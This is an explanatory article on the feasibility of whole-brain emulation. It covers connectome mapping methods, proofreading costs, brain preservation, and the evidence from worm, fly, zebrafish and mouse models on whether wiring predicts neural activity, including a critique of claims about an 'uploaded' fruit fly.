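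The team then expanded the tissue fivefold, which gave a resolution of about 35 nanometres across and 80 in depth. They stained, imaged and washed it seven times to read all 18 tags and five synaptic proteins. The 0.01-cubic-millimetre sample contained about 9 million detectable synapses.

The software used the tags to help find the boundaries between neurons, which made the distance it could trace without an error about four times longer. It then joined fragments with matching tags, even across gaps in the images, which brought the total improvement to eightfold. Joining across gaps matters because a lost or damaged section can otherwise interrupt the tracing of thousands of axons at once. These are the developers' own results, and they apply only to neurons that the viruses had labelled.

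Eighteen tags allow 262,143 combinations, but some are much more common than others. Each tag appeared in about 20% of cells. If the tags spread independently, the chance that two random cells match on all 18 is

(0.2² + 0.8²)¹⁸ ≈ 1 in 1,000.

Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that with 25 tags, only about 10 million of a human brain's neurons, or roughly one in 8,000, would share a barcode with a neuron they connect to. This estimate holds only if all 33 million tag combinations are about equally common. If each tag still reached only 20% of cells, about one in 15,000 random pairs of cells would match, and a neuron with 3,000 partners would have about an 18% chance of matching at least one of them. Position would distinguish many of the matching neurons, and about 40 tags would make matches rare but require more rounds of staining.

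Delivering the tags is harder. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5 to 20% of brain cells. Neurons also have to make the proteins while alive, so barcoding a particular person's brain would require gene therapy throughout the brain before death.

| Method | Resolution | Speed reached | Molecules recorded |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multi-beam electron microscopy | About 10 nm | 3 to 6 mm³ a year per microscope | Very few |
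| LICONN | About 20 nm across, 50 nm in depth | 1.3 mm³ a year per microscope | Several synaptic proteins |
| X-ray imaging by SYNAPSE | 300 nm | 1 mm³ a minute | Very few |
| E11 Bio's PRISM | About 35 nm across, 80 nm in depth | 0.01 mm³ in a pilot study, with seven rounds of imaging | 18 tags and 5 synaptic proteins |

### What researchers have mapped

The first connectome, published in 1986, was of the worm *C. elegans*. John White, Sydney Brenner and colleagues traced its neurons by hand and combined images from several worms. Researchers have since mapped about ten individual worms, including both sexes and several stages of development.

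In 2020, *A connectome and analysis of the adult Drosophila central brain* described a map of about half of a female fruit fly's central brain, with about 25,000 neurons and 3 million connections. A map of a whole female brain, with about 140,000 neurons, followed in 2024.

Two larger fly maps appeared in journals in 2026. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes the first, published in *Nature* in June, which covers a female's brain and ventral nerve cord (the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord) and identifies the muscles and organs that the neurons connect to. In September, a team from Google, the Janelia Research Campus and other institutions published a map of a male's brain and nerve cord. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls this the largest brain map to date.

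| Tissue | Neurons | Proofreading |
|---|---|---|
| *C. elegans*, whole nervous system | About 300 | Complete for about ten worms |
| Fruit fly, whole brain | About 140,000 | Complete for a female, and for a male with its nerve cord |
| Larval zebrafish, whole brain | At least 70,000 | Under way in 2025 |
| Mouse visual cortex, 1 mm³ | About 120,000 | About 1,700 neurons, or 1.4% |
| Human temporal cortex, 1 mm³ | About 16,000 | 104 neurons in the first release, or 0.7% |

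A "complete" map can still contain fragments that haven't been attached to a neuron. Huang, Katz and colleagues (2025) trained a program on corrections that people had made to the male fly map, as described in *Autoproof*. The program attached another 200,000 fragments to neurons that people had already proofread, a job that would have taken one person about four years. This raised the share of connections assigned to a neuron by only 1.3 percentage points, because most of the remaining fragments were tiny.

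Researchers from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded the activity of about 70,000 neurons in one larval zebrafish and then imaged the same brain with an electron microscope. Software had finished its first tracing by 2025, and Schons wrote that the team expected the full connectome in 2026. The project had cost more than $10 million since 2019.

The mouse sample comes from MICrONS, a project funded by the US government. Software found 523 million synapses in the sample. Payne and colleagues write that comprehensively tracing about 1,500 of its neurons took years of work and more than a million manual corrections. Even those tracings are incomplete, because many axons extend beyond the sample.

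The human sample came from an epilepsy operation. Software found about 150 million synapses, and experts needed more than 3.5 hours to correct the reconstruction of each neuron. The sample is only 0.17 millimetres thick, so even a perfect reconstruction would contain mostly pieces of neurons.

Mouse projects now aim for about 10 cubic millimetres, or 2% of the brain. The US National Institutes of Health started the BRAIN CONNECTS programme in 2023. According to Schons, it aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to build the infrastructure for a complete mouse connectome by 2033.

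### The cost of proofreading

The first worm map cost about $16,500 per neuron in inflation-adjusted dollars, or about $5 million for the whole worm. Recent work on larval zebrafish costs about $100 per neuron, including preparation, imaging and proofreading. The zebrafish figure can't be applied directly to mammals, whose neurons are larger and have more complicated branches.

The 2020 fly map took over 50 person-years of proofreading, or about 4 hours per neuron. Schons now puts proofreading at 20 to 30 minutes for a fly neuron but 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron. The 40 hours are for one of the hardest cases, the local axon branches of a pyramidal cell, the main excitatory neuron of the cortex. At $10 an hour, that proofreading would cost $400, and a laboratory buying it as a service might pay $500 to $1,000. Better images have already cut the effort of proofreading pyramidal cell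 axons to about a fifth in a newer sample of mouse hippocampus.

The Wellcome Trust's 2023 report estimated the cost of mapping a whole mouse brain. As Schons summarises it, imaging would cost $200 million to $300 million, with 20 electron microscopes running for about five years. Proofreading would cost another $7 billion to $21 billion, and the whole project would take up to 17 years.

Other authors quote the same report differently. Payne and colleagues say tracing would cost tens of billions of dollars, while Zanichelli and colleagues put proofreading at "upwards of $1 billion". Zanichelli and colleagues also cite the report as putting proofreading at more than 95% of the total cost, which fits Schons's figures. If proofreading cost $1 billion, its share would be only about 80%, so the report's intended figure is probably the higher one.

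### PATHFINDER

In 2025, Google released PATHFINDER, a program that automates much of this work. It first divides the images into fragments of neurons and proposes many ways to join them. A second neural network, trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, then examines a larger part of each proposed neuron and scores how closely its branches, curves and proportions resemble those of a real one. The program rejects joins that score poorly.

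In a sample of mouse cortex, PATHFINDER made about a tenth as many errors in reconstructing axons as the best previous method. With so few errors left, a person could proofread up to 84 times as much tissue in an hour as earlier estimates for a whole mouse brain had assumed. Schons gives the new speed as about 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour. A mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres would then take

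5 × 10¹¹ ÷ 67,200 ≈ 7.4 million hours,

or about 3,700 people working for a year. At $10 to $30 an hour, this would cost $74 million to $220 million.

These figures are consistent with the Wellcome estimate. Without the 84-fold improvement, proofreading the same brain would take about 625 million hours, and $7 billion to $21 billion would pay for those hours at $11 to $34 an hour. PATHFINDER could therefore reduce the cost of proofreading a mouse brain to about the cost of imaging it.

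Google measured the improvement on one sample of cortex with very high-quality images. It could be smaller with damaged sections, poorer staining or other brain regions. Zanichelli and colleagues think the improvement would transform the economics of connectomics if it holds up on other datasets.

At the same proofreading speed, a human brain of 1,200 cubic centimetres would take about 18 billion hours, or 9 million people working for a year. For 1,000 people to finish in ten years, proofreading would have to become another 900 times faster, so in practice software would have to do nearly all of it.

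Several other tools reduce the work by smaller amounts. Huang and colleagues found that their program could provide 90% of the benefit of one proofreading process at a fifth of the cost. *Probe-EM* (2026) reports a tracing method that cuts manual proofreading time by 33.4%.

Stopping proofreading early can also save money. Martinez, Matelsky and colleagues (2026), in *Connectome quality converges predictably to reveal optimal stopping points during proofreading*, tracked simple statistics of the whole network as proofreaders corrected it. These statistics settle predictably, so researchers can estimate how far along they are without knowing the correct map. This is useful for studying how a brain is organised in general, but less reassuring for emulating a particular brain, because the averages can settle while many individual connections are still wrong.

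### From a cubic millimetre to a human brain

A cubic millimetre contains 10¹⁵ voxels of 10 nanometres. An electron microscope that averages 200 million voxels a second needs 5 million seconds to image it, or 58 days. A human brain has 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so it would take

1.2 million × 58 days ≈ 190,000 microscope-years.

Finishing in ten years would require 19,000 microscopes at that speed, or 38,000 if they averaged 100 million voxels a second. Zanichelli and colleagues, citing the Wellcome report, estimate that finishing in a decade would take about 30,000 microscopes, which implies an average of about 127 million voxels a second. The estimates agree because they rest on nearly the same measured speeds, so their agreement is little evidence that those speeds would hold in a project of this size.

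At present prices, 30,000 microscopes would cost $15 billion to $300 billion to buy. Maintaining them for ten years would cost another two or three times as much. Mass production would presumably lower these prices, but the project would still be as large as a major industry.

Imaging a human brain with LICONN at its present speed would take about 890,000 microscope-years. But light microscopes have already imaged whole mouse brains far faster than electron microscopes could, though at lower resolution. If engineers made LICONN 50 times faster without losing detail, the total would fall to about 18,000 microscope-years, or 1,800 microscopes running for a decade. Extra rounds of staining would add to this because the tissue must be imaged again after each one.

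A human brain expanded 16-fold in every direction would fill about 5 cubic metres. Technicians would have to process it in a huge number of pieces, keep the swelling even and work out how the pieces fit together. Nobody has tried expansion at close to this scale.

Schons is more optimistic about cost. He thinks expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER could produce a mouse connectome in five years for about $100 million, although later in the same essay he estimates that the first one would cost in the low hundreds of millions. He multiplies by 1,000 to estimate about $100 billion for the first human brain, and tens of billions for each one after that. All these figures assume proofreading becomes almost entirely automatic. The factor of 1,000 is low for costs that depend on volume, because a human brain is about 2,400 times the size of a mouse brain.

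Imaging a whole brain looks achievable this century if someone funds it, because the methods already work on small samples and microscopes can run in parallel. Automatic tracing is less certain, because software has to follow axons for centimetres through tissue sliced by many knives. Payne and colleagues write that nobody has yet traced neurons through even one millimetre of sliced tissue in all three dimensions.

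### Preserving a whole human brain

Surgeons can provide small pieces of living brain for immediate fixation, but a whole human brain usually becomes available only after death, when its cells have begun to deteriorate. Blocked blood vessels may also keep fixative from reaching some regions.

The fixative has to go in through the blood vessels, and soon, because soaking the brain is too slow to solve this. The chemical has to diffuse half a millimetre to reach the middle of a slice one millimetre thick, but about 45 millimetres to reach the middle of a human brain. Diffusion time grows with the square of the distance, so reaching the middle of the brain would take about 8,000 times as long.

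In 2018 the Brain Preservation Foundation, a non-profit, awarded a prize for preserving a whole pig brain. The winning method pumps in a fixative and then an antifreeze, after which the brain can be stored at about −135 °C. Electron microscope images from different parts of the brain showed well-preserved synapses. This is good evidence that fixative can reach a large brain through its blood vessels, but the judges examined only samples, and nobody traced the whole brain. A human brain is also much larger than a pig's, and after most deaths the procedure could not start as quickly.

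A slow scan is less of a problem once the tissue is fixed, because fixed tissue can be stored for years. Cutting the tissue is a harder problem. Zanichelli and colleagues report that slabs about one millimetre thick give reliable results, but that larger brains are harder to cut smoothly. A human brain is about 93 millimetres high, so it would need more than 90 cuts, some of them over 160 millimetres long. The tracing software would have to match the axons on either side of every cut.

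### Scanning a living brain

A scan that left the brain alive would avoid all of this, but every known way of imaging living tissue hits a physical limit long before it can resolve synapses. Light scatters in brain tissue, so microscopes produce clear images only near the surface. Even without scattering, an ordinary light microscope blurs details smaller than 250 nanometres, which is five times the width of the thinnest axons. Expansion overcomes the blur, but only in dead tissue.

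Imaging with electrons would require slicing the brain. X-rays can pass through the whole head, but finer detail takes a higher dose, and radiation damage already limits the sharpness of X-ray images of dead samples. Magnetic resonance imaging (MRI) is safe, but the signal from each voxel shrinks with its volume. A voxel 10 nanometres wide would give off about 10¹⁵ times less signal than a voxel 1 millimetre wide.

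The living brain also moves with every heartbeat and breath. When surgeons record from single neurons during operations, software has to correct for this movement. A scanner would have to track this movement to within about 10 nanometres throughout the brain for the whole scan.

No method now in development comes close to scanning a living brain at the level of the synapse, though a future technology that could do so can't be ruled out. Plans for a synapse-level emulation therefore assume that the brain is dead before the scan begins and that the scan destroys it.

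## Experiments on whether wiring predicts activity

After a scan that destroys the brain, researchers cannot go back and measure how its neurons behaved. For a synapse-level emulation to work, they must be able to derive that behaviour from the wiring map and from what they know about similar neurons in other brains. They can test this directly in small animals by building a model from a connectome, stimulating it, and comparing the result with what happens in a living animal.

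Such a test is stronger evidence when the model has few free parameters, which are numbers that modellers adjust because nobody has measured them. If a model with one free parameter predicts data that weren't used to set it, the wiring explains most of the model's success. A model with thousands of free parameters might reproduce the same data even if its wiring were wrong.

### The worm

Randi, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Neural signal propagation atlas of Caenorhabditis elegans*, compared the worm's wiring with the effects its neurons have on one another. They genetically altered worms so that light would activate chosen neurons (optogenetics). They then activated neurons one at a time while imaging the worm's head for calcium, which rises when a neuron is active. They measured the sign, strength and timing of the effect for 23,433 pairs of neurons. That is about a quarter of the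 roughly 91,000 pairs among the worm's 302 neurons, counting each direction separately.

The measured effects differed from the predictions of anatomical models. Experiments with mutant worms traced part of the difference to chemical signals that travel outside synapses and so don't appear in a wiring map. The measured effects also predicted the worm's spontaneous activity better than the anatomy did. A better rule for turning synapse counts into predicted effects might reduce the difference, but it would still miss the signals that travel outside synapses.

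Models of the worm do better when recordings help to set their parameters. *A data-driven biophysical network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics* (2025) describes a model of about 15 neurons that control crawling, driven by input from more than 100 others. The modellers used whole-brain recordings to constrain the parameters. The model reproduces basic features of the worm's movement, including its seemingly random switches between crawling forwards and reversing.

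In the journal version, *A data-driven biology-based network model reproduces C. elegans premotor neural dynamics*, the modellers repeated Randi and colleagues' experiment in simulation, stimulating one neuron at a time. Without stimulation, the model settled into a state that favoured forward crawling, a bias that other researchers had also found in the worm's network. Because recordings constrained the model's parameters, these results show that the worm's wiring can produce such activity, but not that the activity could have been predicted from the wiring alone.

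Two larger projects aim to simulate the whole animal. OpenWorm, an open-source collaboration that began in 2011, has built simulations of the worm's neurons, muscles and body. BAAIWorm, a 2024 model from the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence and its collaborators, represents 136 neurons as compartment models and connects them to a simulated body in fluid. Its builders adjusted the connections until the correlations between neurons resembled those in calcium recordings. The simulated worm then moved towards food in a zigzag, as real worms do. Neither project has reproduced the activity of each neuron in a living worm.

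### Why there is still no worm emulation

Researchers published the worm's connectome in 1986, and sceptics often cite the continued lack of a worm emulation as evidence against whole-brain emulation. Davy Deng, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), argues more narrowly in the McGovern Institute's *Can (and should) consciousness be uploaded to a machine?* that the failure shows a wiring diagram alone doesn't contain enough information to simulate a brain. He still considers the worm the most promising place to start, and wants to supplement its wiring diagram with the chemical signature of each connection and recordings of the whole animal as it behaves.

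Schons replies that the worm is unusually hard to record. The best recordings capture about half of its neurons when it is held still and less than a third when it moves freely. Its head is 50 micrometres wide and swings nearly twice that distance every second, while its body bends into shapes that current software cannot track. Modellers have therefore never had the data needed to set the parameters.

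Schons's reply explains why there is no worm emulation, but it doesn't rebut Deng. If modellers need recordings to set the parameters, the wiring alone was not enough. The reply does undermine the stronger claim that four decades of failure show that emulation is impossible, because nobody has yet tried it with adequate data.

Readers of the LessWrong article *No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* disagree about whether the worm's problems carry over to bigger brains. One commenter argues that in a network of a few hundred neurons, each neuron does a specialised job that a model must get right, while in a network of 100,000 the neurons are more interchangeable and the wiring matters more. Another replies that large networks tolerate errors only if the errors are independent and cancel out. A model that misrepresents every synapse in the same way could still fail, much as a tiny dose of LSD changes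 activity across the whole brain. Results from the fly give some support to both views.

### Feeding and grooming in the fly

Shiu, Sterne and colleagues (2024), in *A Drosophila computational brain model reveals sensorimotor processing*, modelled 127,400 neurons of an adult fly's brain with a single free parameter. Every neuron is a leaky integrate-and-fire point neuron with the same properties, which the team took from earlier studies. The neurons differ only in their wiring and in whether their output is excitatory or inhibitory. The membrane time constant is 20 milliseconds, and the input from other neurons, g, replaces R · I in the standard equation. When a connected neuron fires, g rises by 0.275 millivolts for each synapse between the two if the sending neuron is excitatory, and falls by the same amount if it is inhibitory. It then decays with a time constant of 5 milliseconds. Solving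 the equation shows that one spike through one excitatory synapse raises the voltage by at most 0.043 millivolts. The threshold is 7 millivolts above rest, so about 160 synapses have to deliver spikes at the same moment to make a resting neuron fire.

Shiu and colleagues set the free parameter, 0.275 millivolts, so that stimulating the sugar-sensing neurons at 100 spikes a second would drive a motor neuron called MN9 to about 80% of its maximum rate. MN9 lifts the largest segment of the fly's proboscis, the tube it eats through, so its firing shows whether the fly would start to feed.

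They first checked the model against ten types of neuron that earlier experiments had linked to feeding. The model correctly predicted that all ten respond to sugar. Activating any one of the ten makes a living fly extend its proboscis, and the model predicted that MN9 would fire for eight of them. Five of the ten are also necessary for normal feeding, and the model correctly predicted three of those.

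Earlier work had suggested that taste neurons called Ir94e attract flies to low concentrations of salt, but in the model they inhibited feeding. When the team activated these neurons in living flies, they suppressed the response to weak sugar but not to strong sugar, as the model had predicted.

Another test involved grooming, which flies begin when something touches their antennae. Two groups of touch neurons connect to the same neuron in the grooming circuit, one through 103 synapses and the other through 78. The model predicted that only the first group would strongly activate this neuron, although the synapse counts alone suggest that both should activate it. Calcium imaging confirmed the prediction. In the model, the second group also excites inhibitory neurons that cancel its effect, but nobody has yet tested that explanation in living flies.

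The results depend on the real wiring. When the team randomly shuffled the connection strengths, stimulating the sugar neurons activated MN9 in only 1 of 100 simulations, whereas it did so in every simulation with the real strengths.

### What the 91% counts

Shiu and colleagues tested 164 of the model's predictions against living flies, and 91% were correct. Most of the predictions were yes-or-no, such as whether a neuron responds to sugar or whether activating it makes the fly extend its proboscis, so the 91% doesn't measure how closely the model resembles a fly. The team warns that the model's absolute firing rates are unlikely to be accurate.

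Most of the 164 predictions come from one screen, in which the team activated 106 types of neuron in living flies and watched for movement of the proboscis. The model predicted that 11 types would cause movement, and 10 did. Of the 95 it predicted would have no effect, 4 caused movement. The model was therefore right about 101 of the 106 types, or 95%. But only 14 types moved the proboscis at all, so predicting no movement every time would have been right for 87% of them. The more impressive result is that the model found 10 of those 14 with only one false alarm. Its accuracy on the other 58 predictions was 84%, or about 49 correct.

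The tests also involved very little of the brain. Stimulating the sugar neurons at 10 spikes a second activated 45 neurons, and stimulating them at 200 activated 455, or 0.4% of the total. Neurons in the model never fire unless something drives them, so nobody had to silence most of the virtual brain to keep it from interfering with the feeding response, although Schons writes that this was done.

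This silence causes some of the errors. A cell type called Phantom triggers feeding in living flies but not in the model. Phantom inhibits another cell type, Scapula, which inhibits a neuron that drives MN9. If Scapula is normally active in a living fly, Phantom could trigger feeding by shutting it off. In the model, Scapula is already silent, so inhibiting it changes nothing.

The model also depends on an assumption that can't be inferred from the wiring. About 24% of the fly's neurons release the transmitter glutamate, which can excite or inhibit other neurons depending on the receptor. Shiu and colleagues assumed that it always inhibits. When they assumed that it excites instead, false alarms in the screen rose from 1% to 16%, and bitter tastes no longer suppressed feeding in the model. Changing the free parameter by 30% had a much smaller effect, lowering overall accuracy to between 85%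 and 88%.

The model comes close to meeting Zanichelli and colleagues' definition of a minimal brain emulation. It covers about 91% of the 139,255 neurons in the complete fly map, which passes the 90% threshold in their report but not the 95% threshold on their website. It is debatable whether dividing neurons into excitatory and inhibitory counts as distinguishing cell types. Either way, the model comes close to the definition even though more than 99% of its neurons are inactive in a typical test.

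### Motion vision in the fly

Lappalainen, Tschopp and colleagues (2024), in *Connectome-constrained networks predict neural activity across the fly visual system*, modelled 45,669 neurons of 64 types in the part of the fly brain that detects visual motion. Many of these neurons don't fire spikes, so the model represents their voltages instead. Its 1.5 million connections come from the connectome, and whether each one excites or inhibits comes from measurements of transmitters and receptors.

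Each cell type has an unknown time constant and resting voltage, and each kind of connection between two cell types has an unknown strength per synapse. Neurons of the same type share these values, which leaves 734 free parameters. The team set them by training the model on film clips, without any recordings from flies, until a second network could estimate the speed and direction of movement from the model's activity. The second network received only one instant of activity at a time, so the fly model had to detect the motion itself.

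The team trained 50 models in this way and compared the ten best with measurements from 26 earlier studies. Experiments had established whether each of 32 cell types responds more to light getting brighter or darker. The median prediction of the ten models was correct for all 32, and the best model was correct for 30. The models also correctly predicted that two families of neurons, T4 and T5, respond to motion in particular directions and that the neurons feeding into them don't.

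Further tests separated the effects of the wiring and the training. Models with the real wiring but random parameters still predicted responses to brightness well, but not responses to the direction of motion. Models that included only which cell types connect to which, without the detailed wiring, did badly even after training. For motion detection, the modellers needed both the wiring map and training on the task.

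The method may be difficult to extend to a whole brain. Researchers already knew that this part of the brain detects motion, but Ila Fiete, a neuroscientist at the McGovern Institute, points out that nobody knows exactly what most circuits in a whole brain do, so it would be hard to choose tasks for training models of them.

Sebastian Seung, a leader of the project that mapped the first complete fly brain, describes such models in The Transmitter's *Connectomics 2.0* as the start of a new field, connectome-based brain simulation. But flies may also be easier to model than mammals. Mineault (2026), in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?*, notes that fly brains have very similar wiring from one animal to the next, and that this wiring drives much of their function. A rule that holds for one fly is therefore likely to hold for another. The function of mammalian cortex depends more on what the individual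 animal has learned.

### The "uploaded" fly

In March 2026 the San Francisco company Eon Systems released a video of a virtual fly that walked towards food, stopped to groom itself and then ate. In *We've Uploaded a Fruit Fly*, its chief executive, Andregg (2026), announced that the company had produced a "real uploaded animal" with "91% behavior accuracy". He said the company had needed only the connections between neurons, their strengths based on the number of synapses, a map of which neurons excite others and which inhibit them, and the leaky integrate-and-fire model. He acknowledged that the fly couldn't form long-term memories.

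The 91% appears to come from Shiu and colleagues' tests of a brain model with no body, so it does not measure how accurately the virtual fly behaves. Human Progress' *The First Multi-Behavior Brain Upload* gives the brain model's accuracy as 95%, which matches the result for the screen of 106 cell types but not the overall figure.

Two days later Eon Systems published a much more careful account, *How the Eon Team Produced a Virtual Embodied Fly* (2026). Philip Shiu, who led the 2024 study, now works at Eon, and the virtual fly uses his brain model. Every 15 milliseconds, events in the virtual world activate some of the model's sensory neurons. The program then reads the activity of a few output neurons and passes it to the virtual body as commands such as "turn" or "walk forward". The body moves, its sensory input changes, and the cycle repeats.

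| Part of the virtual fly | Where it came from |
|---|---|
| Connections between neurons and their relative strengths | The connectome |
| Whether each neuron excites or inhibits | Software that infers its transmitter from the images |
| Properties of the neurons | Earlier studies, with the same values for every neuron |
| Activity of the visual neurons | Lappalainen and colleagues' trained model, with little effect on behaviour |
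| Which output neurons control turning, speed, grooming and feeding | Published experiments on living flies |
| How strongly those neurons affect the body | Values that Eon chose by hand |
| Leg movements during walking | Controllers trained to imitate real flies |

In a living fly, more than 1,000 neurons carry commands from the brain to the nerve cord, where about 15,000 more turn those commands into movements. Eon used a handful of the neurons that carry commands and simulated none of those in the nerve cord. The connectome could therefore influence when the virtual fly turned, groomed or ate, but it didn't generate the leg movements.

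*No, we haven't uploaded a fly yet* argues that a short script that made the body groom when dusty, eat when it touched sugar and otherwise walk forward would have produced much the same video. The brain model might be doing something realistic, but the video can't show whether it is.

Bingni Brunton and colleagues at the University of Washington made a similar point by attaching a simulated worm brain to a virtual fly body, which The Transmitter describes in *'Digital sphinx' raises questions about connectome models*. They fed signals from the fly's legs to the worm's sensory neurons at random and trained another network to translate the activity of the worm's motor neurons into leg movements. The virtual fly walked like a real one, although worms have no legs. Reviewers of the paper, *The digital sphinx*, thought it overstated how complete connectomes are but welcomed it as a counterweight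 to sensational claims. Virtual flies can also move realistically without a connectome. Janelia's *Artificial intelligence brings a virtual fly to life* describes one that walks and flies under the control of an artificial network trained on the movements of real flies.

Srinivas Turaga, who worked on the visual model, told The Transmitter that any random network connected to the body in Eon's way might produce a walking fly. He is probably right about walking, since the trained controllers produce most of it. His claim is less convincing for feeding, because shuffled connections almost never activated MN9 in Shiu and colleagues' control. Running the virtual fly with shuffled wiring would show how much of its behaviour depends on the connectome, but Eon hasn't reported such a test. According to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*, the company had not released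 the link between brain and body when it announced the fly, so others couldn't run the test.

Shiu told The Transmitter that the virtual fly is not a full copy and that he might prefer to call it a digital twin or an embodied model. Those terms describe it better than "upload" does. Eon combined existing models into a working loop between brain and body, which is useful for research, but the work added little evidence that wiring determines behaviour.

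### Flies that play video games

The male fly connectome published in September 2026 removed one of Eon's limitations. It includes the nerve cord, so modellers can follow signals from the brain to the motor neurons that move the body. Within days, people posted videos of simulated fly brains playing *Doom*, *Minecraft* and the rhythm game *Beat Saber*, and controlling a robot.

Mineault looked for the source code behind these videos and concluded that most of the projects whose code he found don't show a complete path from sensation to movement. The creator of the *Beat Saber* fly said that it had been overtrained on one song, couldn't play others and hardly used its visual input. Some projects put a flexible trained network on top of the connectome, and that network could learn the game while making little use of the wiring. Others trained the connectome model itself to perform the task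 by backpropagation, the standard method for adjusting connections in artificial neural networks.

Lappalainen and colleagues also used backpropagation to train a model built from a connectome, so training alone doesn't make a result meaningless. They kept the relative strengths of connections fixed within each pair of cell types, and they tested the trained model against recordings they hadn't used in training. A score in *Beat Saber* can't show whether the simulated neurons behave like real ones, because it has no counterpart in a living fly's brain.

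### One wiring diagram, many kinds of activity

Training can make the same connectome do such different things because a wiring map leaves many values open. Suppose that a neuron excites itself through ten synapses. If s is the strength of each synapse, its activity r follows

τ · dr/dt = −r + 10 · s · r.

As long as 10 × s is less than 1, activity decays with a time constant of τ / (1 − 10 × s). If τ is 10 milliseconds and s is 0.05, the activity fades over about 20 milliseconds. At s = 0.09 it lasts about 100 milliseconds, long enough to act as a brief memory. At s = 0.11 it grows until something else stops it. The wiring map would show the same ten synapses in all three cases.

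Lappalainen and colleagues' 50 models of a real fly circuit share one wiring diagram and learned to detect motion about equally well, but they differ in how a cell type called T4c responds. In some models T4c responds to upward motion, as it does in living flies. In others it responds to downward motion, and in a third group it has no preferred direction. The average task error was 5.297 for the upward group and 5.316 for the downward group, a difference of less than 0.4%, so performance alone would hardly have revealed which group matched living flies.

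Measuring a single cell type can also improve predictions about other cell types. The models that predicted the wrong preferred direction for T4c also predicted the wrong brightness preferences for two cell types that inhibit it. Keeping only the models that matched T4c's recorded behaviour corrected the predictions for those two types as well.

Manuel Beiran and Ashok Litwin-Kumar studied the problem more generally with pairs of artificial networks. One network, the teacher, represented a brain. The other, the student, had the same wiring, but the researchers treated the properties of its neurons and synapses as unknown. When they trained the student to perform the teacher's task, its neurons often still behaved differently from the teacher's. When they trained it to match recordings from a small subset of the teacher's neurons, the activity of the remaining neurons could match as well.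 This is encouraging for emulation because it suggests that researchers may not have to record every neuron. But a real brain may contain mechanisms that the student's equations lack, in which case no choice of parameters would make the two match.

How well wiring predicts activity also depends on how dense the wiring is. Lappalainen and colleagues built artificial networks that recognised handwritten digits, then tried to predict their activity from the wiring and the task. The typical correlation between actual and predicted activity was 0.85 when each neuron connected to 10% of its possible partners, but 0.38 at 80%. When they also used noisy estimates of connection strengths, the correlation exceeded 0.9 at every density. Real brains are sparsely connected, which makes prediction easier, and better measurements of synaptic strength would help further.

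### Stimulating neurons

Zanichelli and colleagues write that passive recordings are often insufficient to determine a model's parameters. Two neurons may fire together because one drives the other, or because an unrecorded third neuron drives both. The recordings would look alike, but a model built on the wrong explanation would fail as soon as something changed the third neuron's activity.

Researchers can tell these cases apart by activating one neuron and watching the others. *Towards principles of brain network organization and function* (2024) argues that such experiments reveal causes, whereas recordings show only correlations, and that they capture every kind of interaction between neurons, including those that are not visible in the anatomy. Randi and colleagues' experiment on the worm is the largest such experiment described here.

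Stimulating every neuron in a larger brain would take far too long, so researchers have to choose which ones to stimulate. *The fly connectome reveals a path to the effectome* uses the fly's wiring to pick out promising groups. In its simplified model of the brain, activity breaks up into small circuits, and stimulating one has little effect outside it. If living flies work the same way, researchers could study the circuits one at a time. The circuits' independence is so far only a prediction from the wiring, and the paper says further stimulation experiments must test how far signals spread.

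### Zebrafish and mice

The best data for testing a model would come from recording an animal's neurons and then mapping the wiring of the same animal. Such datasets are extremely rare. In most of the fly tests, the wiring came from one fly and the recordings from others.

The larval zebrafish whose wiring researchers are now mapping is one exception. ZAPBench, a benchmark released in 2025, uses about two hours of recordings of that fish's brain activity. Given a stretch of past activity, a program has to predict roughly the next 30 seconds, and its score is the average error across neurons. The first programs tested used only past activity because the connectome wasn't ready. The best of them beat simple baselines, so the activity is partly predictable without the wiring. Once the connectome is available, researchers can add it to the same programs and see whether their errors fall.

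The MICrONS sample of mouse visual cortex is another exception. Before mapping its wiring, researchers recorded tens of thousands of its neurons while the mouse watched films. Neurons that respond to similar visual features are more likely to connect than their positions alone would predict, even when they lie in different layers or visual areas. Wiring in the mouse therefore carries information about function, but this tendency across many neurons isn't enough to work out an individual neuron's responses from its connections, let alone predict its activity from moment to moment.

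### Limits on recording a whole brain

According to Zanichelli and colleagues, no experiment has simultaneously recorded individual spikes from more than 90% of the neurons in any animal's brain. Calcium imaging covers nearly the whole brain of a larval zebrafish, but it is too slow to separate spikes that come close together. Voltage imaging can resolve single spikes, but so far only in tens of thousands of neurons. Electrodes are also fast, but inserting them damages tissue, and the best record only several thousand neurons at a time.

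Schons measures the gap in data points per second. In the 1980s, electrodes could sample about five neurons 200 times a second, or 1,000 data points a second. Optical imaging can now sample about a million neurons 20 times a second, or 20 million data points. That is a 20,000-fold increase in 40 years, although Schons gives it as 1,000-fold. Sampling every neuron 200 times a second would take 14 billion data points a second for a mouse, 700 times the present rate, and 17.2 trillion for a human, 860,000 times the present rate.

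If the rate kept doubling about every 2.8 years, as it has since the 1980s, it would reach the mouse figure in about 26 years and the human figure in about 55. This projection is optimistic, because recording more data points per second doesn't help if light can't reach the neurons. The record of a million neurons was set in the mouse's cortex, near the surface of the brain. Most of a human brain lies far deeper, and imaging it would also require genetic changes to its neurons and extensive surgery.

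Zanichelli and colleagues expect wiring maps to remain far ahead of recordings for the foreseeable future. They therefore propose collecting wiring, activity and molecular data from the same worms, fish and flies, and using the data to learn how to predict function from structure. To emulate a human brain, researchers would have to predict the properties of nearly every neuron this way, and they could check the predictions for only a small fraction of them.

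## Evidence on the biology that a wiring map leaves out

If a property missing from the wiring map is the same in every brain, researchers need to measure it only once, in any suitable tissue. If it depends on the type of cell, the scan has to show each cell's type, and researchers can then look up the property in a reference catalogue. But if it differs between two synapses of the same type because of what the individual has learned, the scan has to measure it at every synapse.

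Zanichelli and colleagues consider it an open question which details a faithful emulation needs. The table shows where each kind of detail would most likely have to come from. The entries for glia and memory inside cells rest on little evidence.

| Detail | Measure in every brain | Infer from cell type | Learn once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Synaptic strength | Size of each synapse | Part of the variation in release probability | How size relates to strength |
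| Dendrites | Shape | Ion channels | How each channel works |
| Electrical synapses | Perhaps their strength | Which cells they join | How they pass current |
| Neuromodulators and neuropeptides | Perhaps receptor levels in each region | Which cells release and detect them | What each receptor does |
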